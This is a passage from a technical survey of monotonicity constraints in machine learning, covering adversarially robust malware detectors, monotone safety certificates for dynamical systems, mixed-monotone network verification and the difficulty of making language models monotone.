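The constraints in the last section expressed a belief about the world or a rule for treating people. A builder may also want a constraint because someone will try to manipulate the model, as attackers constantly do with detectors of malware (malicious software). Many detectors score a file without running it, using features such as the system functions it uses. Attackers can lower the score by adding content typical of harmless programs. Spam filters have the same weakness. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that adding a few ordinary words could get spam past them.

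Removing content is harder for attackers than adding it, because the malware may need that content to work. This gives files a natural order, in which one file ranks above another if it has all the other's features and more. A detector is monotone in this order if adding features never lowers its score.

### Counting only evidence of harm

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features in a file and flags the file if the total is at least 4. A malicious file has two suspicious features with weights of 3 and 2, so its total is 5. If features common in harmless programs have a weight of −1, adding two of them reduces the total to 3, and the file passes. If no weight can be negative, adding features can't reduce the total below 5, so the file is still flagged.

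Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that training pushes the weights of harmless features in such a detector to zero, so these features only help to set the threshold. The detector treats every file as harmless unless it finds enough evidence of harm.

The drawback is that harmless features can no longer count as evidence that a file is safe. Suppose a legitimate backup program has the same two suspicious features as the malware, along with many features typical of office software. An ordinary detector can use the extra features to tell them apart. A monotone detector must score the backup program at least as high as the malware, so it either misses the malware or raises a false alarm on the backup program.

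### The first monotone detectors

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature of an existing detector. For example, anyone can remove a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but malware authors would struggle to obtain one. The detector can therefore treat a missing signature as suspicious.

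The original detector had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. Switching packers would turn one feature off and another on, so Incer and colleagues replaced them with a single feature for whether a program uses any packer. They dropped features that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories.

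They then trained boosted trees with XGBoost's monotonicity constraint, using data on 1.1 million programs. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. Incer and colleagues call this difference of 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector also had about twice as many features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the constraint.

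Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one did. This caught 73% of malware, again with about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector flagged 56% of the malware by itself, and none of the changes they considered easy could undo those detections. The ordinary detector caught a further 17%, but an attacker could still alter those files to evade it.

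Fleshman and colleagues tested non-negative weights on two malware detectors and two collections of email. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the share of malicious files or spam that got through after an attacker with full knowledge of the detector added content.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
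| Malware, from raw bytes (MalConv) | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, from short byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

The malware detectors lost accuracy mainly by missing more malware. MalConv's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed. Fleshman and colleagues had expected no evasions from the non-negative version, but 0.6% still succeeded. They traced these to MalConv's padding of short files to a fixed length. This was an early sign that non-negative weights alone do not make a detector monotone in a file's contents.

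Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, found a smaller loss of accuracy on 129,013 Android apps. Requiring non-negative weights reduced evasion from 96.7% to zero, and the share of malware the network missed stayed at 6.29%. False alarms rose from 21 to 75 per 10,000 harmless apps. Penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them gave worse results on every measure.

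### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. In a July 2019 post, Microsoft reported that it was using three of them. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three blocked malware that the other models missed. Microsoft gave no false-alarm rate for the monotone models in the post and acknowledged that they detect less malware overall than ordinary ones. It therefore runs them alongside the ordinary models and uses another model to combine all the results into a verdict.

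The guarantee may not hold for that verdict. Under the either-one rule of Incer and colleagues, a flag from the monotone detector is always enough. If a combining model weighs all the scores, additions that lower the ordinary models' scores could still change the outcome. Microsoft does not explain how its combining model handles this. Its later product documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among Defender's defences.

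### The features must be monotone too

Non-negative weights help only if adding content cannot lower the features. Suppose a feature measures the share of a file's text made up of a suspicious character. If that character accounts for 10 of 100 characters, the share is 10%. An attacker who adds 100 other characters lowers the share to 5%, whereas a count of the suspicious character would stay at 10.

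Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) generalize this in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They call a detector robust to a specified set of attacker changes if no sequence of those changes can turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. If the changes can never lower any feature and the classifier is increasing in every feature, then the detector is robust, because no sequence of changes can lower the classifier's output.

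They also prove the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitable features. One way to see this is to use the detector's own output as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The allowed changes can never turn a 1 into a 0, so the feature is monotone, and so is a classifier that repeats it. In principle, requiring monotonicity therefore rules out no robust detector. But this construction requires a robust detector to start with, so it doesn't help a builder choose features.

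In experiments, the choice of features made a large difference. Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they had chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected. The table gives each model's AUC (the ranking measure used earlier for credit models) and the share of programs that no attack got past the detector.

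| Model | AUC, 40 features | Attacks resisted, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Attacks resisted, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.899 | 100% | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 0.690 | 100% | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% | 0.927 | 73.5% |

With the EMBER features, the monotone models were less robust than the ordinary ones. With the 40 chosen features, the ordinary models resisted almost every attack, so the monotonicity constraint added little in this test. The constraint also covers additions that the eight attacks did not try, but the monotone network had a much lower AUC as a result. Gimenez and colleagues preferred an ordinary random forest on the 40 features, which had an AUC of 0.946 and resisted 98.5% of attacks.

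They also built ERDALT, a system that learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For instance, if a change lowers one count by one and raises another by one, their sum stays the same and is safe to use. ERDALT learns such combinations and passes them to a monotone network. On the EMBER features, it reached an AUC of 0.930 and resisted 96.0% of attacks. It is provably robust only if training includes every change available to the attacker and each change always shifts the features by the same amount.

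### Keeping the strongest evidence

A newer design needs a constraint only in its last layer. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, treat an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the names of the permissions it requests. Their detector, MalSets, works in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers.
2. A small network with no sign restrictions converts each list into 200 scores.
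3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest score among all the app's strings.
4. A final layer with no negative weights combines these 200 maxima into one score for the app.

Suppose there were only two positions, and an app's two strings scored (5, 1) and (2, 3). The maxima would be 5 and 3. Adding a string that scores (1, 4) would raise the second maximum to 4, while adding one that scores (0, 0) would change nothing. The network processes each string separately, so a new string cannot alter the scores of the others. Adding strings therefore never lowers the maxima or the final score.

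The first layer of an ordinary network adds up the contributions of all the features, so negative contributions can cancel positive ones. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of such a network, the strongest attacker still evaded it every time.

They tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google's Play Store. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 and then received labels for 400 uncertain apps each month. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. Five simulated attackers could each make up to 100 additions per app. They ranged from one that added harmless code at random to one with full knowledge of the detector. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most malware and most of its alarms are correct. Evasion is the share of detected malware that the strongest attacker could alter to escape detection.

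| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets was by far the best monotone detector, and without an attack it also scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison. But the constraint lowered its F1 by about a fifth, nearly as much as the 23% drop for the linear detector. So its lead over the other monotone detectors comes largely from a design that was already better without the constraint.

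The text encoder helps because it can process strings that first appeared after training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period. Using more strings also makes it less likely that a harmless app has every feature the detector can detect in a malicious one. By Herzog and colleagues' count, this problem, which the backup example illustrates, affected 32% of malware when detectors used 10,000 selected features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with all strings.

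The zero evasion rate covers only malware that MalSets detected in the first place. Its F1 of 38.4 means it missed many malicious apps, raised many false alarms, or both.

Herzog and colleagues also trained the detectors on apps that the strongest attacker had altered. The unconstrained version of MalSets reached an F1 of 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. When the attacker also tried to keep altered apps from being selected for labelling, the unconstrained version fell to 30.3, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4. The constraint is most useful against attackers who adapt to the detector and its retraining, but it lowers F1 by almost ten points when nobody attacks.

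### Changes the guarantee does not cover

These guarantees hold when an attacker adds features, but not when the attacker removes suspicious ones. An attacker who rewrites malware to do the same harm with fewer suspicious features may still lower its score. Herzog and colleagues call this an open problem and note that monotonicity also does not stop attackers from tampering with the training data.

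The guarantee also fails if the step that turns a file into numbers is not monotone. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) report in *MAL2GCN* that several studies found the non-negative version of MalConv vulnerable to added content. They attribute this to its input layer, which prevents the whole model from being monotone even if every weight is non-negative. Their own detector starts from counts of the system functions and text strings in each part of a program. Non-negative weights reduced its accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.4%, but Kargarnovin and colleagues claim the guarantee only for code added inside the malware's functions.

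In image recognition, an attacker can make any pixel lighter or darker, so the changes have no fixed direction and no order on the pixel values matches them. Fleshman and colleagues found that non-negative weights gave some protection against simple attacks, but that stronger attacks defeated them.

The guarantee depends on what the builder assumes attackers can do, as the digital signatures show. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted signature, and accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Microsoft later described malware that carried valid certificates, often because attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses, so its monotone models ignore certificates. If an attacker did obtain a signature that the detector of Incer and colleagues trusted, the file's score could fall without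 violating the monotonicity constraint. The guarantee covers only the changes the builder has specified, so the builder has to revise that set as attackers find new methods.

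## Does monotonicity make larger systems easier to prove safe?

The malware detectors in the last section resist added content because a monotone score can only move one way. The same fact gives exact limits on the output of any monotone function. Over a box of inputs, the function takes its lowest value where every input is lowest and its highest value where every input is highest. Take

f(a, b, c) = ab + c²

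with a between 1 and 2, b between 3 and 4, and c between 0 and 2. The function increases in all three inputs there, so its lowest value is 1 × 3 + 0 = 3 and its highest is 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. The box has eight corners, but the other six don't matter. With 100 inputs there would be about 10³⁰ corners, and two evaluations would still be enough. If the function decreases in one input, the ends of that input swap places. For ab − c², the lowest value is 3 − 4 = −1 and the highest is 8 − 0 = 8.

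Without monotonicity, the two corners may not bound the output. If (c − 1)² replaces c², the same two corners give 4 and 9, but the value at a = 1, b = 3, c = 1 is 3. Solver-based verification of ordinary networks is slow because the solver has to find such dips.

### Proving that a system stays safe

Many safety questions concern a system that changes over time, such as traffic on a motorway. The system's state is a list of numbers, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and any outside disturbance. The system is monotone if raising any number in the state or the disturbance never lowers any number in the next state.

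*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) includes a test on a motorway with 1,000 segments. The state is the density of vehicles in each segment. Every density starts at 5 or below, vehicles enter the first segment at a rate of up to 7.5, and the motorway is unsafe if any density exceeds 40.

A simulation covers only a limited time. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time. It is a score for each state, with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η, that meets these conditions:

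1. Every starting state scores at most γ.
2. Every unsafe state scores at least η.
3. If a state scores at most δ, so does the next state, whatever the disturbance.

The system starts at or below δ and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the motorway, the score is the highest density in any segment, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 40. A segment at a density of 10 passes on vehicles at a rate of 15(1 − e^(−0.7)), or about 7.55. If every segment is at 10 and vehicles enter at the maximum rate of 7.5, the first segment's density falls slightly and the others stay at 10. Because the system is monotone, lower densities or a lower inflow cannot produce higher densities at the next step. This one evaluation therefore proves that densities starting at or below 10 never exceed it.

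### When a monotone certificate exists

This score is itself monotone, since adding vehicles never lowers it. Alavi and colleagues prove that a builder can restrict the search to monotone scores if the unsafe region is closed upwards, meaning that every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. A monotone system is then safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists. If the system is safe, the proof constructs one:

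1. Take every state the system can reach, and add every state that lies below one of them. Give all these states a low score and the rest a high one. This score is monotone.
2. No unsafe state has a low score. Otherwise some reachable state would lie above it and be unsafe too.
3. A low score never turns into a high one. A low-scoring state lies below a reachable state, so its next state lies below that state's next state, which is also reachable.

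A similar result covers systems in which a controller chooses the inputs.

Congestion and drug overdoses meet the requirement that the unsafe region be upward-closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. Blood potassium doesn't meet it, because low levels are dangerous as well as high ones. If the only inputs are disturbances, a builder can still prove safety separately for each side, reversing the order for the low side. This is harder with a controller, because the same control actions must avoid both dangers. An obstacle in the middle of a robot's path doesn't meet the requirement in either order, because there are safe positions on both sides of it.

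### Learning the certificate from corners

The proof doesn't help to find a score when the only description of the system is a simulator. Alavi and colleagues therefore train a monotone network to produce the score. They cover the possible states with boxes and check only the corners:

- In a starting box, the top corner must score at most γ.
- In an unsafe box, the bottom corner must score at least η.
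- In any box whose bottom corner scores at most δ, the state that follows the top corner must also score at most δ.

Training penalises failures at these corners. If the penalty reaches zero, the three conditions hold at every state in the boxes, because both the score and the system are monotone. Most penalties cannot give such a guarantee. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) used the same principle to train networks that never underestimate a monotone function.

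Large boxes can make the test fail even when the system is safe. In a two-segment motorway with a steady inflow of 8.3, one box covered all densities from 0 (an empty road) to 40. At the top corner, where both segments have a density of 40, the first segment takes in vehicles faster than it can pass them on. Its density reaches about 41.7 after one step, which is outside the box. Splitting the box eventually produced a proof, but it took 103,000 boxes.

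Allowing more time worked much better. In a K-step certificate, the score must stay low for the first K steps, and any K low scores in a row must be followed by another low score. With K = 100, the congestion at the top corner had time to clear, and the original four boxes were enough.

The score comes from a Max-Monotone Network, which extends Joseph Sill's min-max design with a branch that takes the highest raw input and a small monotone network that rescales each branch's maximum before the final minimum. Within a 12-hour limit, this design certified the motorway and a population model with 2,000 species, while Sill's original design and an ordinary network with non-negative weights certified neither. But in all the benchmarks, a state is unsafe if any single value passes a threshold, which is exactly the case that the highest-input branch suits.

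### How hard the benchmarks were

The table shows the largest example of each type:

| System | States | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Population of cooperating species | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

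Every sample count equals the number of states plus 3K + 1, so the count grows slowly if K stays small. Alavi and colleagues prove that it grows at most in proportion to the number of states, assuming that the number of boxes doesn't also grow. But for the ribosomes, they doubled K from 2,500 to 5,000 when the number of states doubled from 500 to 1,000, and the time rose almost fourfold.

They compared their method with Fossil 2.0, which alternates between training a certificate and searching for counterexamples, and with a method by Anand and Zamani, which relies on a Lipschitz constant and dense sampling. On the population model, both other methods succeeded with two species, but with three or more they either failed to finish within 12 hours or ran out of memory. Neither uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing that a system is monotone.

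These results don't show that the learned network is necessary. The single evaluation at a density of 10 proves the motorway safe, whereas certifying it with the network took 151,001 samples. The oscillators are just as easy to prove safe, although the method also had to learn a controller for them. If they all start at the highest permitted angle and the controls are zero, their pulls on one another cancel and none of them moves. By monotonicity, oscillators that start lower can't rise above that angle. A more informative test would use systems for which such simple certificates don't work.

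The method also assumes that the system is known to be monotone. Alavi and colleagues established this from the equations, although training used only the simulator. The oscillator model, for instance, is monotone because the program keeps all angles between 0 and 45 degrees and the coupling is weak enough for the length of each time step. Someone with only a simulator could test sampled pairs of states but might miss a violation, and the certificate could then be wrong without warning. The simulator must also accept any state the method requests and match the real system.

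### Networks that rise and fall

Corner bounds can also work for functions that aren't monotone. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference between two monotone networks, g − h. Over a box of inputs, the output is at least g at the bottom corner minus h at the top corner, and at most g at the top corner minus h at the bottom corner. Functions that split into increasing and decreasing parts, in this way or a somewhat more general one, are called mixed-monotone.

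These bounds are valid but usually not exact, because g and h cannot both be at opposite corners at once. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of 1 − |x − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Two ways of splitting it give different bounds:

| g | h | Bounds | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

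The bounds cannot be narrower than the function's total rise plus its total fall, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. The split in the second row reaches that limit, but its bounds are still twice as wide as the function's actual range. Dividing the box at x = 1 makes its bounds exact, because the function only rises on one side and only falls on the other.

Fingerhut and colleagues tightened the bounds by adding a penalty on bound width to the training loss. For a wavy function of one input, this reduced the average width from 1.82 times the sampled range to 1.004 times, with no loss of accuracy. For a model of two water tanks, the width fell from 1.88 times to 1.000. Much larger penalties flattened the functions and made the predictions worse. Without the penalty, the networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, with R² (the share of variation they explain) at most 0.011 lower.

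They also compared the corner bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, two methods behind the verification tool α,β-CROWN. All three methods bounded the same networks, which they had trained without the width penalty. The table gives the width relative to the sampled range:

| Layers | Two corners | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

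With eight layers, the corner bounds took 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 54 for CROWN and about 4,300 for α-CROWN. For a single check, α-CROWN gives better bounds and four seconds is acceptable. The corner method is more useful when a program needs bounds continually, such as during training or while controlling a machine. Interval propagation, which carries lower and upper limits through each layer, gives identical bounds for these networks but took about ten times as long as the corner method.

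The tests used small regression problems. The largest difference was with 100 inputs, where the corner bounds for the monotonic network were 1.17 times the sampled range and another standard method gave bounds 360 times the sampled range for an ordinary network. That comparison is unreliable because at least one of the ordinary networks had not learned the function well. With 20 inputs, where both types of network were accurate, the figures were 1.07 and 1.77. The bounds apply only to the network's output, which may differ from the behaviour of the system it imitates.

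### Can any system become monotone?

Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can become part of a larger monotone one. Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, prove this for continuous-time systems whose rates of change satisfy a Lipschitz condition. They replace each state variable with a lower and an upper limit, which doubles the number of variables. The lower limit changes at the lowest rate possible within the current limits, and the upper limit changes at the highest.

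If one set of limits contains another at the start, the first still contains the second later. The larger system is therefore monotone when sets of limits are ordered by containment, and a single simulation of it encloses every state the original system can reach. This order also solves the problem of the obstacle in the robot's path, because widening the limits can never make them safe if a set of limits counts as unsafe whenever it includes an unsafe state.

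This approach loses precision because the limits always describe a box. Suppose a system rotates every point by 45 degrees at each step, starting from a square with x and y between −1 and 1. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners the system cannot reach, and the width grows by √2 again. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. If x ≥ 1.5 is unsafe, the real system is safe because its x never exceeds √2. But the box reaches x = 2 after two steps, so the larger system is unsafe and has no certificate.

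The theorem's equivalence therefore holds for the larger system, not the original. A certificate for the larger system proves the original safe, but the original may be safe even if no such certificate exists. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) reduces this loss of precision by changing coordinates, which replaces upright boxes with slanted ones.

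Computing the limits can also be hard. Abate and colleagues note that the tightest version requires solving an optimisation problem at each point, and that the number of cases in an explicit formula may grow exponentially with the number of states. For a system known only through a simulator, computing the limits means finding the lowest and highest rates in a box, which is the problem monotonicity was supposed to remove.

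Some systems can be verified with less work. In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) divide a system into monotone parts whose connections may reverse direction. They learn a monotone score for each part. If the connections also satisfy a matrix inequality, the sum of the scores is a safety certificate for the whole system. A system that fails this test may still be safe.

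They tried it on a ring of 50 genes in which each gene's product promotes the next, except that the last suppresses the first. Each part of the ring is monotone, though the whole is not. The proof took 15 minutes and 3,100 samples, but this was again an easy case. All concentrations started at or below 0.2, and the state was unsafe only if all 50 were at least 0.8 at once. At 0.2, a product breaks down at a rate of 2 while production adds at most 1, so no concentration could rise above 0.2.

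## Can a language model be made monotone?

The models discussed so far take numbers, categories or sets of features as inputs. The closest to text is the malware detector MalSets, which processes each string in an app separately, so its score never falls when an attacker adds one. In a prompt, extra words can change the meaning of the words already there, so anyone who wants a monotone language model first has to decide how to order texts from lower to higher.

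### Adding words

The simplest rule would rank a text above another if it contains the same words in the same order, plus some more. Consider three instructions:

1. Take the tablet.
2. Do not take the tablet.
3. Do not forget to take the tablet.

Each instruction contains the one before it. For a model that predicts whether the patient should take the tablet, the correct outputs are yes, no and yes, which neither consistently rise nor consistently fall as words are added. The word "unless" is just as awkward, because adding "unless you are pregnant" to "Take the tablet" reverses the instruction for pregnant readers and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

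Even a single "not" has no fixed direction. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, a statement and a claim about the same event, either of which could contain "did not". The models had to decide whether the claim was true:

| | Claim: John visited | Claim: John did not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement: John visited | True | False |
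| Statement: John did not visit | False | True |

This is the exclusive-or pattern that a monotone lattice cannot represent. Adding "not" to the statement makes one claim false and the other true, so no function that is monotone in either negation can give all four answers. Yet the models answered most of the questions correctly. With two irrelevant statements added to the prompt, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%.

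Doan and colleagues also found a part of each model's internal state that tracks whether the claim is negated. When they replaced that part with the corresponding part from another prompt, Qwen3-8B's answer changed as predicted 88% of the time on their hardest check. A language model that handles negation therefore needs at least one step that isn't monotone.

### Entailment

Logical entailment is a better way to order texts. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (2015) treats entailment as a partial order and trains a network to give each text a list of numbers, so that comparing two lists indicates whether one text entails the other. The order on the lists is exact, but the match between that order and entailment is learned, so the network can be wrong about a new pair of texts.

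*Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024) points out that entailment is, strictly speaking, a preorder rather than a partial order, because two different texts can entail each other. For example, "The shop is open" entails "The shop is not closed", and vice versa. A monotone model would have to give both texts the same output.

Ranking individual words does not give the order of whole sentences. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) gives two short examples:

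- **Upward entailment.** "Jack is a dog" entails "Jack is an animal", so replacing a word with a more general one preserves the truth.
- **Downward entailment.** "All animals need water" entails "All dogs need water", so here the replacement has to be more specific.

The surrounding words determine the direction of entailment. In an example from *HELP* (2019), the noun and verb after "some" can both be made more general, so "Some boys are happily dancing" entails "Some people are dancing". "No" reverses the direction, so "No people are dancing" entails "No boys are happily dancing". With "exactly three", neither sentence entails the other.

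*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes the linguist Bill MacCartney's remark that "constructions which are not upward monotone are surprisingly widespread". Examples include superlatives and the "if" part of a conditional. Linguists still disagree about how to classify some words, including "only".

Older language models often got the direction of an inference wrong. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) found that models trained on two standard datasets did worse on downward inferences than on upward ones, and that accuracy depended on which direction was more common in the training data. The best models in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) handled negation well in most tests. They learned this without a built-in constraint, and a constraint that fixed one direction for every word would undo some of that progress.

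Entailment gives a sound rule for one kind of output, the probability that a claim is true. "It will rain on Monday morning" entails "It will rain on Monday", so the first can't be more probable than the second. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) uses this rule to test models. But a builder can't use entailment to decide how helpful or cautious an answer should be.

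### New facts that defeat a conclusion

Another possible order ranks one set of facts above another if it contains all of the other's facts and more. Deductive logic is monotone in this order, because adding premises can't remove a conclusion that the original premises entail.

Most everyday reasoning is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses this term for reasoning whose premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so that further information can overturn the conclusion. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, gives medical diagnosis and the interpretation of experiments as examples.

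The philosopher John Pollock described two ways to defeat a conclusion. Suppose a nurse reads 39°C on a thermometer and concludes that a patient has a fever. A reading of 37°C on a second, more accurate thermometer is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to believe the opposite. Learning that the first thermometer is broken is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for the conclusion without showing that the patient's temperature is normal. If the nurse then learns that someone repaired the thermometer before the reading, the conclusion is justified again. Confidence in a fever should therefore rise, fall and rise again as the facts accumulate.

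A fact can even change whether another fact counts for or against an action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that giving people pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but becomes a reason against it if they take pleasure in other people's suffering. A model constrained to rate an action higher the more pleasure it gives would get such cases wrong.

Language models have trouble withdrawing conclusions even without a monotonicity constraint. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on conversations that state general rules about invented things and then add facts one at a time. The invented names kept the models from relying on remembered facts, such as that penguins cannot fly. Nearly all the models were better at accepting facts that confirmed their current conclusion than facts that defeated it. Several identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but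 still didn't change their answer.

In the harder conversations about general rules, GPT-5.1, by then an older OpenAI model, reached the right conclusion only 55.1% of the time. A constraint that kept confidence from falling as facts were added would make this fault permanent.

### Texts with a natural order

Some small families of texts do have an order. For example, a builder could fix every word of a medical note except the number in "The patient rates the pain as 3 out of 10" and require the predicted urgency never to fall as that number rises. Confidence in a scientific result could similarly rise with the number of independent laboratories that have confirmed it. Independence matters because ten newspapers that copied the same report provide no more evidence than one.

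Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) suggest two more cases in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*. "The medication has severe side effects and requires medical supervision" is a stronger warning than "The medication has side effects". "Explain this process safely without providing actionable steps" is a stricter instruction than "Explain this process". They argue that a model's response should respect such differences.

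But the rest of the text can reverse the direction. In the medical note, "all else equal" holds all the other words fixed, and those might include "where 1 is the worst pain imaginable", in which case a higher number means less urgency. The builder must exclude such texts or find a way to recognise them, and no fixed list of words will catch them all.

The builder also has to order the outputs. A stronger warning should make a model less likely to recommend taking the medicine unsupervised and more likely to recommend seeing a doctor. "More cautious" has no exact meaning for a written answer until someone defines a score for caution.

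### Reading a number from the text first

One solution is to let an ordinary language model extract a number from the text and apply the constraint only after that. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) does this for words such as "few", "some" and "most". A small network estimates a proportion between 0 and 1 from the language model's internal state. Each of eight labels, from "none" to "all", has a learned centre on the same scale, and the system chooses the label whose centre is closest to the estimate.

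The program keeps the centres in increasing order, so the boundary between two neighbouring labels is always halfway between their centres. If the centres for "some" and "most" are 0.50 and 0.78, the boundary is 0.64, and a rising proportion can move the label from "some" to "most" but not back. The system can also combine labels by multiplying their centres. "Most of most" gives 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61, which is below the boundary, so it becomes "some".

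The guarantee covers only the step from the estimated proportion to the label. Nothing ensures that the estimate rises when a text describes a larger proportion. Zhang and Alanwar tested how much this matters on 900 combinations such as "most of most", using a language model with 7 billion parameters and correct answers calculated from the system's own centres. The system was always right when given the true proportion, as its design guaranteed, but was right only 31.2% of the time when it had to read the proportion from the text, so almost all the difficulty was in the step without a guarantee. A similar system without their training method was right 25.4% of the time.

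A model whose inputs are already numbers can be monotone from input to output, even when it reads a long sequence. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) proves this for a model that condenses a borrower's history into running summaries, as Tan's credit model does, but takes several measurements per period instead of one. The proof requires the builder to know whether an increase in each measurement should raise or lower the score, and words provide no equivalent information.

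### Monotone layers inside a transformer

Cooper and colleagues apply the constraint inside the language model instead. A transformer represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Its layers alternate between attention, which mixes information from different words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word's state separately.

Cooper and colleagues argue that attention should handle negation and exceptions, because these depend on how words relate to one another. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward networks can also weaken or cancel a meaning that attention has established. The researchers suspect that attackers exploit these cancellations, so they make only the feed-forward networks monotone.

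They first choose p directions in the space of hidden states. Each direction gives a state h a score. One direction might measure how severe a described risk is, for example. The directions are the rows of a matrix A, so the p scores are Ah. They propose finding the directions by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts that people have ranked, or by taking them from existing classifiers. A state h′ ranks above h if it scores at least as high in every direction.

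The new layer is

F(h) = h + A†g(Ah).

Here g is a small network that takes the scores and outputs an increase or decrease for each. It has non-negative weights and increasing activations, so it is monotone. The matrix A† turns these score changes into a change in the hidden state. Cooper and colleagues choose A† to make AA† the identity, so the scores change by exactly the amounts g outputs.

The proof for one layer takes three steps:

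1. Let s = Ah and s′ = Ah′ be the scores of two states, with s ≤ s′ in every direction.
2. The scores after the layer are AF(h) = Ah + AA†g(Ah) = s + g(s), and likewise s′ + g(s′).
3. Because g is monotone, g(s) ≤ g(s′). Adding s ≤ s′ gives s + g(s) ≤ s′ + g(s′).

For example, suppose a state has two numbers and the one direction is their sum. A† then adds half of any change in the sum to each number. Let g(s) = s for positive s. The states (1, 2) and (5, −1) have scores of 3 and 4. The layer turns them into (2.5, 3.5) and (7, 1), with scores of 6 and 8, so the second state still has the higher score.

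### Why the guarantee stops at one layer

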